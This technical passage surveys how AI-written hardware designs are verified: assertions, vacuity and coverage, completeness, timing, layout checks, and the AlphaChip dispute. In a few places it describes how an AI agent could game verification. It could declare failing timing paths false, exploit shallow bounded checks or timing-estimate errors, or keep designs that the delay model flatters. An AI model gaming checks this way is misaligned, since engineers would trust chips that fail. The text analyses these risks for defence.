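| 3 | 37 cycles after 12 hours | 5 of 10 correct; 38 cycles after 4 hours | 26 of 50 correct; 47 cycles after 4 hours |

The first result is striking, but it's unclear from the slides whether the two minutes include the time spent finding and checking the helpers. The other two properties gained about ten cycles each but remained inconclusive. Three examples are too few to establish a success rate, and Nvidia concludes that the method needs to scale better. Its engineers spend about 8 percent of their time getting proofs to finish, compared with 25 percent debugging and 25 percent writing verification code.

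Language models can write the assertions too. In the same slides, Synopsys scores AI-written assertions on how well they test the intended logic, whether they raise false alarms, and coding style. With its database of examples, the model scored 75 percent on a linked-list queue and 61 percent on an arbiter, but never more than 5 percent on a more complex scheduler. Infineon's Saarthi agent handles the whole job, from planning the properties to running the proofs. The share of properties that such an agent proves is hard to interpret, because the agent chooses the properties and trivial ones are easy to prove. A high share also doesn't mean that the properties cover the design's intended behaviour.

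### Wrong invariants and wrong assumptions

Roughly half of the helpers in Nvidia's table were unusable, but they could not make the proof unsound. The tool accepts a set of helpers only if it can prove the whole set by induction, and that proof must fail if any helper is false in some reachable state. A bad helper therefore only wastes computing time, whether a person, a language model or a random generator suggested it.

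The tool doesn't check assumptions, so a wrong one can lead it to prove a false statement. Wolf's introductory example shows this, although he uses it only to demonstrate the software. A 4-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 1 at every tick unless someone resets it. The code assumes that the counter is never 10 and asserts that it is never 15. The real counter reaches 15 after 15 ticks, but it must pass through 10 first. Because the assumption makes the tool ignore every run in which the counter reaches 10, the tool reports a full proof that the counter is never 15.

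In SystemVerilog, a suggested property that is harmless as an "assert" can be dangerous as an "assume". The Synopsys tool generates both. According to Google's part of the slides, it can also correct some of its own mistakes, including tautologies and rules that pass only because their trigger never occurs. That would not help with the counter, whose assertion has no trigger. A cover statement would help, because the tool would report that the counter can never reach 12, which an engineer would recognize as wrong.

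Engineers should prove that the circuit supplying the inputs satisfies each AI-written assumption, as they should for the constraints in an equivalence check. When inputs come from outside the chip, there is no such circuit to check, so a person has to review the assumption.

### Formal checks on processors that an agent rewrites

Engineers checking a RISC-V processor can use the open-source library riscv-formal instead of writing the rules from scratch. It contains a few hundred small checks that work on any core with a standard reporting port. For each completed instruction, the port shows the registers and memory locations it read and wrote, and the address of the next instruction.

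Some checks each cover one type of instruction and compare the reported changes with the RISC-V definition. Others compare instructions with each other, for example to check that a register still holds the value last written to it. Wolf reports that the checks found bugs in several well-known cores and in Spike, the software simulator that the Design Conductor agent used as its reference. The most common mistake was in a jump instruction that should set the lowest bit of its target address to 0.

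Formal checks can also catch bugs that simulation misses. LUBIS EDA, a formal verification company, describes a core that tested whether a branch's target address was valid before deciding whether to take the branch. An invalid target shouldn't matter if the branch isn't taken.

The checks that riscv-formal generates are bounded by default, usually to between 10 and 50 cycles. Users set the depth of each check, and a check that is too shallow can pass without testing anything. An instruction check assumes that an instruction of the right type completes in cycle N. If the processor can't complete one by then, no run satisfies the assumption, so the check passes. YosysHQ includes a cover check to help users choose depths that avoid this.

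The checks can't find faults that involve several cores. Users often replace the multiplier and divider with simpler operations, so those units need their own proofs. Wolf described one version of PicoRV32 as "fully verified", but the QiMeng-TheoremV agents later found the FENCE fault in PicoRV32.

In 2026, the auto-arch-tournament project made formal checks part of an agent's design loop. Its code is on GitHub as FeSens/auto-arch-tournament, according to PulseAugur's *AI research loop optimizes CPU architecture, boosting performance by 92%*. According to AI Beat (2026), the agent started from a textbook RISC-V core with five pipeline stages, no caches and no branch prediction. In each round, it proposed changes and edited the RTL. Each change had to pass formal verification against the instruction set definition, simulation alongside a reference model, and synthesis for an FPGA (a chip that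 users can configure as any circuit). The project kept the change only if the core also ran the CoreMark benchmark faster.

In just under ten hours, the agent tried 73 ideas and the project kept 10. Some of the other 63 may have been correct, because the project also rejected correct changes that brought no speedup. CoreMark performance rose by 92 percent, from 301 to 577 iterations per second. The estimated clock speed rose from 135 to 199 MHz, and the core did about 30 percent more work per cycle. The final design was 56 percent faster than VexRiscv, a well-optimised open-source core. The project's author concluded that "the verifier is not commodity", meaning that the checks were harder to build than the agent loop.

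This is a stricter gate than Design Conductor or BLOOM had, since neither reported a formal proof. How strict it is depends on the depth of the checks, which AI Beat doesn't give. One of the accepted changes involved a counter in riscv-formal's reporting port, so the project probably uses that library. If so, its proofs are bounded unless the author changed the default setting.

The depth matters for at least one of the ten changes, which moved division into a separate unit that takes several cycles. If that unit produces one bit per cycle, a 32-bit division takes more than 32 cycles. A 20-cycle check of the division instruction would then pass before any division finished. Replacing the divider with a simpler operation would avoid the problem, but would leave the real divider unproved. Simulation against the reference model might still catch a fault in the divider, if the test programs divide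 numbers that trigger it.

The speed figure also depends on timing software. A Hacker News commenter who had used the same software with a similar FPGA board wrote that designs above about 175 MHz had failed on the hardware. The commenter suspected that the agent was exploiting an error in the timing estimates. This was one person's experience from more than a year earlier, but if the same limit applied here, the gain would fall from 92 percent to about 69 percent.

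The project's author has since turned the method into a benchmark, *HWE Bench* (fesens). Language models get 15 rounds to improve a similar core, and only designs that pass the formal checks receive a score. The best designs from five of the six model configurations beat VexRiscv, and GPT-5.5 at its highest setting came first, 86 percent above the baseline. If these checks are bounded too, a processor with a bug like the one in the 32-bit counter would stay on the leaderboard.

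## Measuring whether a set of properties is complete

A design can obey every property that engineers have proved and still be useless, because nobody wrote a property for something it has to do. Suppose an AI model writes a queue for up to 16 words, and a property checker proves three rules about it:

1. When the queue holds 16 words, it does not accept another.
2. When the queue is empty, it does not offer a word.
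3. Whenever a word leaves, it is the oldest one in the queue.

A dead queue, which never accepts data, satisfies all three properties because it never fills up, never offers anything and never delivers a word that could be wrong. It would even be the best design these properties allow for an optimiser that reduces area, since it needs no memory.

A subtler fault is more likely. The queue has one counter for words that have arrived and another for words that have left, and it should accept a word while the difference between them is below 16. Suppose the AI's design compares only the arrival counter with 16. This stuck queue handles its first 16 words correctly but never accepts a seventeenth, and it also obeys the three rules.

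### Rules that pass for trivial reasons

*Sanity checks* are automatic tests that engineers run after a proof succeeds, and *Sanity Checks in Formal Verification* names vacuity and coverage as the two leading kinds. A rule passes vacuously if the design satisfies it in a trivial, unintended way. Tools usually test for this by checking whether the rule's trigger can ever occur. The dead queue never holds 16 words and no word ever leaves it, so the tool flags rules 1 and 3. It does not flag rule 2, because the dead queue is always empty.

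Rewording a rule can hide a vacuous pass from this test. For example, "The queue never holds more than 16 words" has no trigger, so the tool has nothing to flag. A broader test checks whether a stricter rule would also pass. It catches the dead queue, which never holds more than 0 words. But broader tests can take much more computing time, and Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. The stuck queue passes both tests, because its first 16 words set off every trigger and fill the queue.

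Assumptions can prevent a working queue from ever moving data, just like the dead queue. Suppose one assumption is that the sender offers a word only while the receiver is asking for one, and another is that the receiver asks only while the queue has a word to offer. Each sounds reasonable, but together they prevent any word from moving, so a queue that scrambles its data would pass. Siemens warns that conflicting constraints can produce such false passes even when each property is sound.

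A cover statement for "a word leaves the queue" would expose the problem. Verification Academy's *Minimizing Constraints to Debug Vacuous Proofs* reports that most of the bugs engineers miss in formal checks of industrial designs can be traced to a failing cover, meaning an event that should be possible but that the tool cannot reach. Engineers then have to find the constraints that block the event. If only one constraint is responsible, they can find it among 1,000 in about ten runs by switching off half of the remaining candidates each time.

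### How much of the design the proofs involve

Engineers use coverage measures to look for parts of the design that the properties do not check. In *Coverage Models for Formal Verification*, Feng, Chen and Muchandikar want these measures to help show whether a project needs more assertions and whether the proven ones cover the intended logic.

**Cone of influence.** A property's cone is all the logic that can affect the signals it mentions, traced back through the registers. Logic outside every cone is unchecked. For example, if the queue also has an "almost full" output that no rule mentions, this measure will flag the logic that serves only that output. But logic inside a cone may be unchecked too. Rule 3 mentions the output word, and its cone contains the memory and both counters. The dead queue therefore scores well if the AI only fixed the "accept" signal at 0 and left the rest of the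 circuit in place. The useless rule "the output word equals itself" also has the memory in its cone.

**Proof-based coverage** counts only the logic that the solver needed for its proofs. The dead queue can satisfy rule 3 whatever its memory contains, so a short proof doesn't use the memory, and the tool reports it as unchecked. A rule may have several proofs, so the result depends on which one the tool finds. This measure doesn't expose the fault in the stuck queue. The proofs need the memory and both counters to show that words leave in the right order, and they need the faulty comparison to show that the queue never overflows, so the tool would count the faulty comparison as covered.

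Engineers can use **mutation** to grade properties as well as testbenches, by planting a fault in the design and checking whether any property fails. If the stuck queue's "accept" signal is fixed at 1, the queue overflows and rule 1 fails. If the signal is fixed at 0, the queue never accepts data, but every rule still passes. This shows that the set is missing a rule about when the queue must accept data.

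The engineer might then add a rule that the queue accepts a word in the first cycle after reset. Each planted fault now makes a rule fail, so the tool marks the signal as covered, yet the stuck queue still passes. Slides from AMD, *Second Generation Completeness Analysis of Formal Assertions on Compatibility of RISC-V Cores*, explain that a fault counts as covered if the properties detect it in any one scenario, although other scenarios may go unchecked. Bormann (2009), in *Complete Functional Verification*, calls the method heuristic because it gives no guarantee about faults other than the planted ones. The method also cannot plant a fault in logic that the AI left out.

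### Properties that allow only one behaviour

A stronger test ignores the design and examines the properties alone. A set of properties is complete if any two designs that satisfy it give the same outputs for the same inputs. If P(x, y) means that input sequence x and output sequence y satisfy all the properties, the set is complete when

P(x, y) AND P(x, y′) implies y = y′

for every x, y and y′. The three rules fail this test, because a dead queue and a working queue both satisfy them and behave differently.

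Claessen, in *A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (2007), describes an analysis of this kind that searches for "forgotten cases", in which the properties do not constrain an output at some point in time. For the queue, it could report that the "accept" signal may be either 0 or 1 in the very first cycle. These rules close the gaps:

- The queue accepts a word exactly when it holds fewer than 16.
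- It offers a word exactly when it holds at least one.
- The word it offers is always the oldest.

Two queues that satisfy these rules both start empty. If they hold the same words at one tick and receive the same inputs, they accept and deliver the same words, so they also hold the same words at the next tick. The stuck queue breaks the first rule when it refuses its seventeenth word while it still has room.

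The rules do not specify the output word when the queue has none available. They should not, because no other circuit reads the output then. Claessen's method lets users mark such cases as intentional. Bormann independently developed the same criterion, in a method that lets users state when an output matters. For the queue, the test then compares the output word only when one is available.

A complete set of properties can still be wrong. "The queue never accepts a word" and "the queue never offers a word" together completely describe the dead queue. The test shows that the properties fully determine the outputs, but a person still has to judge whether those outputs are correct.

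### Chaining operations into a complete description

Testing completeness directly is hard for a large design because it amounts to a sequential equivalence check between two circuits described only by their properties. Bormann's method, which OneSpin sold as GapFree verification, makes the test manageable by describing a design as a series of operations. Each property covers one operation and specifies its starting state, the inputs that trigger it, the outputs during it, and its ending state.

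Bormann's example is a memory chip controller, which must open a row of cells before reading or writing it. One property covers a read from a new row. The controller starts in a waiting state with another row open. Over the next nine cycles, it closes that row, opens the new one, sends the read command and returns the data. It ends in the waiting state, with the new row's address in a register called last_row. Another property covers a two-cycle write to a row that is already open.

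A property checker proves each property on the circuit, starting from any state that meets its starting condition. A completeness checker then examines the properties without the circuit:

1. After reset and after each operation, every permitted input must trigger some next operation. This finds forgotten operations, such as a write to a new row.
2. Each operation must determine everything that decides which operation comes next.
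3. Each operation must determine every output that matters for its whole duration, with no gap before the next operation takes over.

If all these checks pass, then by induction every input sequence has a chain of operations that determines the outputs. Each check involves only one operation and its possible successors, so it stays small.

The second check would catch a read property that omits last_row. Two controllers could both satisfy such a property but store different values in last_row, and so react differently to the next request. Bormann points out that simulation would hardly ever expose a wrong value in last_row. A wrong value usually causes only an unnecessary change of row, after which the controller still reads the right data. The data is wrong only if the next request happens to be for the row wrongly stored in last_row.

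Bormann lists a 32-bit processor, bus interfaces and memory controllers among the method's industrial applications, and reports that no further bugs turned up in modules that had passed. Bormann worked for OneSpin and so had a stake in the product. *Complete Formal Verification of a Family of Automotive DSPs* describes the method's use on signal processors for cars.

The main obstacle is the skilled labour required, and becoming an expert can take two years. An expert covers 2,000 to 4,000 lines of RTL a month, so a module of 200,000 lines, about the largest the method suits, would take 50 to 100 months of expert work. Processors can take less work. *Gap-free Processor Verification by S2QED and Property Generation* generates the properties automatically from a model of the instruction set, which would suit AI-designed RISC-V cores because their instruction set is already written down.

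The method also relies on knowledge of the circuit's internals, which engineers often get from its designers. For an AI-written circuit, a language model could suggest the starting states, as it can suggest helper invariants, but the tools would still have to prove each suggestion.

### Scores for machine-written assertions

Most research on AI-written assertions measures something weaker than completeness. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark with three tasks. In one, models turned descriptions by formal verification experts into 79 assertions, and a tool compared each with the expert's own version. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, matched 45.6 percent exactly. Another 12.6 percent of its assertions were strictly stronger or weaker than the expert's. When asked to state that an arbiter is never in more than one of three conditions at once (on hold, busy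 or continuing a grant), GPT-4o ruled out only all three together, so a design that allowed two at once would pass.

In a different task, models had to write an assertion from the code alone. There was no expert version to compare with, so the benchmark counted any assertion that the tool could prove. GPT-4o wrote a provable assertion for 90 percent of the state machines within five attempts. One of these assertions was for a four-state machine whose inputs decide which state follows the third. It required only that the next state be one of the other three, so a machine that ignored its inputs and always went from the third state to the first would also pass.

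Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, also compare each assertion with a reference. Their small specialised model beat the best general model by an average of 22.7 percentage points on the more complex assertions. Comparing assertions with references measures translation well, but a set of perfectly translated assertions can still leave half the design unchecked.

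Müller, Jha and colleagues measured how much of a design whole sets of assertions cover in *Modular End-to-End Pipeline for Formal Property Verification using Large Language Models*. Their models wrote assertions from the specifications of a timer and a pattern generator, two blocks in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The models saw only the signal names from the code, so they could not simply copy what the circuit does. About 95 percent of GPT-5 mini's valid assertions for each block were non-vacuous, but the sets covered only 67.6 percent of the timer and 38.4 percent of the pattern generator. A vacuity check alone would have rated Gemma 3, a smaller model, about equally, because its assertions were also mostly non-vacuous, but they covered only 8.3 percent of the timer and 0.9 percent of the pattern generator.

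### SVApshot's record of present behaviour

When engineers already trust a module, they can use its code as the specification. *Will AI mess my RTL?* presents SVApshot, a tool that records a module's current behaviour as assertions and checks later edits against them. A language model reads the code and proposes assertions until it produces no new ones, and Cadence's JasperGold tries to prove them. The model gets up to five attempts to repair each assertion that fails. The proven assertions form the snapshot, which takes roughly an hour to create and costs about €0.50 in model fees.

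The team tested SVApshot on 14 modules, some from the open-source Sargantana processor and some from company projects. With GPT-4.1 mini, JasperGold's measure of how much of the design the proven assertions check ranged from 39.3 to 100 percent, with a median of about 79. These are some of the results:

| Module | Lines of code | Assertions proved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic logic unit | 173 | 35 of 46 | 100% |
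| Multiplier | 294 | 81 of 115 | 98.9% |
| Bit counter | 139 | 3 of 59 | 93.9% |
| Instruction scoreboard | 96 | 12 of 22 | 86.0% |
| Page-table walker | 419 | 96 of 107 | 52.8% |
| Branch unit | 140 | 12 of 14 | 42.0% |
| Address-translation buffer | 372 | 37 of 43 | 39.3% |

Coverage did not follow the share of assertions proved. The bit counter reached 93.9 percent with three assertions because all three concern its only output. They may specify that output fully, or they may only involve most of the logic that produces it. Coverage was lower for control logic than for arithmetic. It also depended on the model, with Llama 3.3 reaching only 1.8 percent on the multiplier.

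SVApshot, the tool from Homs Gisbert's thesis *LLM-Assisted Assertion Generation for Formal Property Verification* (2025), stops when the model proposes no new properties, which may happen before the set is complete. Homs Gisbert had planned to use coverage as the stopping rule but dropped it.

Two trials tested whether a snapshot catches errors. In one, the researchers planted a timing error in the scoreboard, and an assertion failed. In the other, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to restructure an arbiter without changing its interface. The new version connected a request to the output in the wrong state, and an assertion caught that too. Both modules had high coverage, so the trials don't show how many errors the snapshot of the address-translation buffer would miss.

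An equivalence check against the old module is stronger when an edit should change nothing, because it compares every output. A snapshot is more useful when an edit is supposed to change some behaviour, because it shows which recorded behaviours changed, while an equivalence check would fail as expected.

SVApshot cannot detect bugs that are already in the module, as its developers acknowledge, and its repair step can turn those bugs into requirements. Suppose engineers take a snapshot of the stuck queue. The model may correctly propose that a queue with room accepts a word. JasperGold refutes this with a run of 17 words, so the model repairs the assertion by limiting it to the first 16. The model may also add an assertion that the queue never accepts a seventeenth word, which is true of the current design. If an AI agent later fixes the queue, that assertion will fail and the snapshot will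 report the fix as an error.

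## Layout, timing and power checks before manufacture

An equivalence proof leaves out gate delays and the physical imperfections of wires. If each position in the simple 64-bit adder takes 15 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second) to pass on its carry, a carry from the lowest bit needs 960 ps to reach the top. At 1.48 GHz the clock ticks every 676 ps, so the output register stores the sum before its upper bits have settled. The chip then adds wrongly even though its netlist is logically correct. A chip with a correct netlist can also fail because two wires are too close together to print reliably, or because the supply voltage sags when much of the chip switches at once. Engineers check for these faults separately, mostly after the tools have placed the gates and routed the wires.

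### Checking the drawn shapes

Design-rule checking (DRC) compares the layout, a file of polygons on numbered layers, with a list of rules from the foundry (the company that makes the chip). Typical rules set the minimum wire width and the minimum gap between wires. If wires on one layer need a gap of 140 nanometres, the tool can grow every shape by 70 nanometres on each side and report any separate wires that now overlap. The tool checks every shape on the chip, so it also catches rare violations.

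Before software can check a layout, someone has to turn the foundry's written rules into code. *Rule2DRC* (2026) tests how well language models can write these rules as scripts for the open-source checker KLayout. Some of the rules come from SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. A script that applied a rule to the wrong layer could report no violations on a layout that has many.

Layout-versus-schematic comparison (LVS) checks whether the shapes in the layout form the intended circuit, which DRC doesn't check even with perfect rules. The tool identifies a transistor wherever a strip of gate material crosses doped silicon, then follows the metal to find which transistors are connected. It compares the resulting devices and connections with those in the netlist. If two wires touch by mistake, the layout has one connection where the netlist has two, and the comparison fails.

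Layout-versus-schematic (LVS) checking compares the structure of the layout with that of the netlist. It doesn't check function, so it will pass a layout that matches a faulty netlist. If engineers have already proved the netlist equivalent to the RTL, a clean LVS result extends that proof to the layout, provided both checks used the same version of the netlist.

### Setup and hold times

A register stores its input correctly only if the input is steady for a short time before the clock tick (the setup time) and after it (the hold time). Static timing analysis checks both conditions on the paths between registers. It uses the netlist, the resistance and capacitance of the wires, a library of gate delays, and a constraints file that defines the clocks.

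A signal that leaves one register at a tick must reach the next register before the following tick:

t_out + t_max + t_setup + t_margin ≤ T + s

Here t_out is the time the first register takes to output its new value, t_max is the longest delay through the logic, t_margin allows for irregular clock ticks, and T is the clock period. The skew s is how much later the clock reaches the second register than the first.

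At 1.48 GHz, T is 676 ps. Suppose t_out is 40 ps, the setup time 15 ps, the margin 20 ps and the skew 0. That leaves 601 ps for the logic. A path with 590 ps of logic passes with 11 ps of slack, or spare time. The slow adder fails, with a slack of -359 ps.

The hold condition stops a new value from arriving so early that it overwrites the old one before the second register has stored it:

t_out + t_min ≥ t_hold + s

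The hold check uses the shortest delays. If one register feeds another directly, with t_out = 30 ps, a hold time of 10 ps and a skew of 25 ps, the path fails by 5 ps, and the tool must add a gate to delay the signal. Lowering the clock speed can't help because the hold condition doesn't depend on the clock period. A chip with a hold fault may therefore fail at any speed, whereas a company can sell a chip with a setup fault as a slower model.

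Timing analysis covers every path without test inputs, including rare cases such as the adder's long carry. The tool works forward from the registers and keeps only the latest and earliest arrival times at each gate. A chain of 30 stages with two alternative routes per stage has 2^30 paths, about a billion, but finding the latest arrival takes only 60 additions.

However, gate delays vary with manufacturing, voltage and temperature. Foundries supply delay models for several process corners, such as slow, typical and fast transistors. Slow corners usually expose setup faults, and fast corners usually expose hold faults. The 590 ps path would pass an analysis of the typical corner alone, but if logic is 20 percent slower at the slow corner, the path takes 708 ps, which is longer than the whole clock period.

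### Constraints that switch checks off

Because timing analysis ignores what the logic computes, it also reports paths that no signal can take. Suppose a signal passes through two selectors, each with a slow route of 350 ps and a fast one of 100 ps. One control bit sets both selectors, so when the first uses its slow route, the second uses its fast one. No signal takes both slow routes, but the tool adds their delays and reports a 700 ps path. An engineer can declare this a false path so that the tool stops checking it.

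If that declaration names only the registers at the two ends, it exempts every path between them. An optimiser could then save area by making the fast paths slow too. The equivalence check would still pass because the function is unchanged, and the timing report would show no violations, but the chip would fail.

A multi-cycle path is one that has two or more clock cycles to settle. Two cycles at 1.48 GHz last 1,351 ps, enough for the slow adder. Treating the adder's path as multi-cycle is valid only if the output register does not load new data on the first clock edge after the inputs change. Engineers can prove this with a property checker.

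Wrong constraints often produce no warning. A forgotten clock, for example, can leave its registers unchecked. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SDCoder*, had language models write constraint files for 140 tasks, loaded the files into an open-source timing analyser, and compared the resulting constraints with references. GPT-6.1-sol wrote 129 files that loaded without errors or warnings, but only 94 were correct, so 27 percent of the clean files were wrong. The team's own smaller model got 126 of the 140 right. In training it, the team penalised unwanted exceptions more heavily than missing ones, which makes sense because a missing exception usually causes a false alarm, while an unwanted one can hide a real fault. The tasks supply the timing requirements, so the scores don't show whether a model can work out for itself that a path is false.

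Constraints also describe conditions outside a block, such as when its inputs arrive. Krishna and colleagues report that the brief for the VerCore processor required the agent to assume that inputs arrive 70 percent of the way through each cycle, which is 473 ps into the cycle at 1.48 GHz. If the real memory responds later than that, the processor can fail even though its timing report shows no violations.

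Timing closure is the process of fixing paths until a design reaches its target speed. *LATCH* (2026), which applies language models to this process on FPGAs, lists constraints as modifiable, along with placement and routing. Correcting a mistaken constraint is legitimate, but the easiest fix for an agent rewarded for meeting the target is to declare the failing path false. This is a good reason for GateTruth's rule against editing timing constraints.

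### Signals that cross between clocks

Most large chips have several clocks. If two of them are unrelated, a signal sent from one to the other can change at any moment, including just as the receiving register is storing it. The register may then become metastable, meaning its output hovers between 0 and 1 before settling at random. No setup condition can hold for such a crossing, so engineers normally tell the timing tool to ignore it.

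The usual remedy for a single bit is a synchroniser, two registers in a row on the receiving clock. The first may become metastable, but it has most of a cycle to settle before the second reads it. The average time between failures is roughly

e^(t/τ) / (w × f_c × f_d)

where t is the time available to settle, τ describes how quickly the register settles, w is the length of the dangerous moment around each tick, f_c is the clock frequency, and f_d is how often the signal changes. Suppose τ and w are both 10 ps, the clock runs at 1.48 GHz, and the signal changes 100 million times a second. With 600 ps to settle, the circuit fails about once in 2.4 trillion years. If an optimiser moves 400 ps of logic in between the two registers, only 200 ps remain, and it fails every five and a half minutes. That move is a form of retiming, which a sequential equivalence check can accept as correct.

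Numbers with several bits need more care. When a binary counter goes from 0111 to 1000, all four bits change, and a receiver on another clock may read a mix of old and new bits, such as 1111. Designers often send counters in Gray code, in which only one bit changes at a time, to avoid this. An equivalence checker that assumes every register reads clean values could pass a design in which an AI has replaced the Gray code with ordinary binary. Specialised clock-domain-crossing tools trace signals between registers on different clocks to look for unsafe crossings, but they too rely on a correct list of clocks.

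### Power, voltage drop and wear

Most of the power that a busy digital circuit uses goes into charging wires and gate inputs:

P = αCV²f

C is the total capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, and α the fraction of the capacitance that charges in an average cycle. C, V and f are nearly fixed once the layout is finished, but α depends on what the chip is doing. Idle transistors also leak a little current.

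The formula can help identify doubtful power estimates. *From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) describes a student competition in which teams prompt language models to write Verilog. It reports estimated power for the two winning designs, an encryption circuit (5.68 milliwatts at 57 MHz) and a serial-port controller (2.29 microwatts at 71 MHz). The encryption circuit's estimate is about 2,500 times higher, although it has only 2.7 times as many cells. At the stated 1.8 volts, the controller's estimate implies that only about 10 femtofarads of capacitance charge per cycle. That is roughly the input capacitance of a handful of gates, but the design has 2,392 cells, and its clock alone should charge more than that. The figure may contain a unit error, or the tool may have assumed that almost nothing switches. Both designs passed DRC and LVS with no violations,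 but those checks cannot detect errors in power estimates.

The supply voltage also drops as current flows to the gates. If a region draws 0.5 amperes through a supply network with a resistance of 0.1 ohms, it loses 50 millivolts. If that slows the logic by 8 percent, the 590 ps path takes 637 ps and exceeds its limit of 601 ps. The clock-gating changes that AI agents make to save power can worsen the problem, because the current jumps when a large block's clock turns back on.

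In electromigration, a strong current pushes metal atoms along a wire over months or years until the wire breaks or touches its neighbour. In the usual model, doubling the current density cuts the wire's life to about a quarter. Tools compare the current in each wire with the foundry's limit, because a chip can pass every factory test and still wear out early.

Engineers estimate these currents either by simulating programs or by assuming a rate of switching. The simulated programs may not include the worst moment, and no shortcut like the one in timing analysis covers all workloads exactly.

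### How these checks differ from a logical proof

| Check | What it covers | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence checking | Every permitted input | The reference and the constraints |
| Design rules | Every drawn shape | The foundry's rules and their translation into code |
| Layout versus schematic | Every device and connection | The netlist and the rules for recognising devices |
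| Static timing | Every path without an exemption | Delay models and timing constraints |
| Voltage drop and electromigration | Every supply wire | Electrical models and the assumed activity |

The physical checks can be as exhaustive as an equivalence proof, but they start from measurements. An AND gate's delay, for example, is an estimate for a range of chips that haven't been made yet, while its logical function is exact by definition. Engineers add margins to allow for errors in these estimates.

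Heavy optimisation uses up those margins. If an agent tries thousands of designs and keeps the one with the fastest reported speed, it will tend to pick designs whose delays the delay model underestimates. The final design's reported speed is likely to be too optimistic, even if the model is accurate on average. A second timing tool, or a delay model the agent had no access to, would give a fairer estimate.

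### AlphaChip and the dispute over its layouts

Before software places the small gates, engineers decide where to put macros, which are large blocks such as memories. Google's AlphaChip, described in *Nature* in 2021, learned to do this through reinforcement. It places one macro at a time and receives a reward at the end based on estimated wire length, density and congestion. The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

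A poor placement can make a chip slower or impossible to wire, but it doesn't change the circuit's logic, and the usual checks still apply. The dispute over AlphaChip is therefore about quality. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compared AlphaChip with human experts, a commercial placer from Cadence, and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random moves and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. They concluded that the humans and simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip.

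*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply by AlphaChip's developers, argues that the comparison was unfair. It says the critics did not train the system on other chips first, used a twentieth as many machines to collect experience, stopped training early, and tested on 45- and 12-nanometre processes, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below. It also says that Google used AlphaChip layouts for 10 blocks of its TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p, 25 of Trillium and 7 of its Axion processor, and that *Nature* investigated the complaints and upheld the original paper.

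The critics have since revised their study to answer most of this. They started from Google's own pre-trained model, used about ten times as many collecting machines' worth of jobs as before, doubled the recommended training and added 7-nanometre tests. Their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in a 45-nanometre process with a target period of 1,300 ps were:

| Method | Slack of slowest path | Wire length (AlphaChip = 100) | Effort |
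|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | -230 ps | 100 | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | -230 ps | 87 | 896 CPU-hours |
| Cadence placer | -144 ps | 70 | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | -97 ps | 78 | Under 12 hours |

None of these layouts met the target, so the figures compare the methods but don't describe a finished design. Across nine tests, annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, but AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations in six. The case for annealing is therefore less clear than Cheng and colleagues suggest, although it needs much less computation. Human experts had a clearer advantage, beating AlphaChip in five of six tests on the larger designs.

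On public designs, the evidence favours the older methods. Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts shows that they were good enough for production, and Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat two commercial placers in a blind internal study in 2020. But outsiders can't repeat that study, and as of November 2025 Google had not fully released the data and code behind the *Nature* paper. Both sides have a stake in the result, since Google developed AlphaChip and Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, an earlier placer that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat.

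Newer systems try to fix AlphaChip's weaknesses or automate more of the flow. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues for learning the reward from expert layouts, partly because good placement also depends on factors like power delivery. *OpenLayout* (2026) has language-model agents control the flow from the first floor plan to the final adjustments after routing, including fixing violations.

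### Layouts built by agents

Agents still fail more often than they succeed at turning a specification into a finished layout. Wong (2026), in *IC-Atlas*, tested six agents on this task, using independent programs to check their layouts for function, timing and physical faults. Only 25 percent of the final digital designs passed. Some agents had trouble preserving valid designs while trying to improve them, which suggests that the surrounding software should save every version that passes.

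An agent can do well on a simple processor at little cost. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu (2026) had Claude models build two versions of a basic RISC-V core from short written specifications and run the layout tools. Four runs took just over two and a half hours in total and cost $9.80 in model calls.

| Design | Process | Target period | Setup slack | DRC violations |
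|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cycle core | SkyWater 130 nm | 10,000 ps | +16 ps | 0 |
| Five-stage core | SkyWater 130 nm | 10,000 ps | +1,927 ps | 0 |
| Five-stage core | ASAP7 | 676 ps | +9.17 ps | 0 |
| Five-stage core | ASAP7 | 640 ps | -6.65 ps | 0 |

The 1.55 GHz in the title comes from the last row, where the core missed its target but the tool calculated that it would work with a clock period of 646.65 ps.

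All four layouts passed DRC, but Hsu reports no LVS, power or voltage-drop results and does not name the process corners. After routing, each netlist also ran 40 standard test programs correctly in simulation. The simulation gave every gate the same delay, so it doesn't independently check timing. Hsu acknowledges that the tests don't replace a formal equivalence check, which would be routine to add.

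SkyWater's kit describes a real production line, so a factory could make the 100 MHz designs. ASAP7 is a predictive kit that Arizona State University and Arm created for research, and no factory makes chips with it. The 1.5 GHz results, like VerCore's 1.48 GHz, are therefore useful for comparing designs on the same kit but don't predict the speed of a real chip, as Hsu also notes.

Some AI-optimised circuits have been manufactured. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that its models had improved circuits used in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. The student competition's two winning designs, and nine others that mentors and professional engineers finalised, have passed signoff for SkyWater's process and gone to the factory. Mirfasihi and colleagues' speed and power figures are still estimates, including an improbable 2.29 microwatts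 for the serial-port controller. Measurements on the finished chips could test them.

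## Why analog and mixed-signal circuits resist formal checking

Timing analysis can reduce a logic gate to a few delays because the gate's output only has to settle near one of two voltages. In an analog circuit, such as an amplifier or a radio receiver, the voltages in between matter too, so a checker can't replace them with 0s and 1s. Even chips that are mostly digital usually contain analog blocks, for example to generate the clock. Engineers still check these blocks mainly by simulation.

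### From equal outputs to close enough

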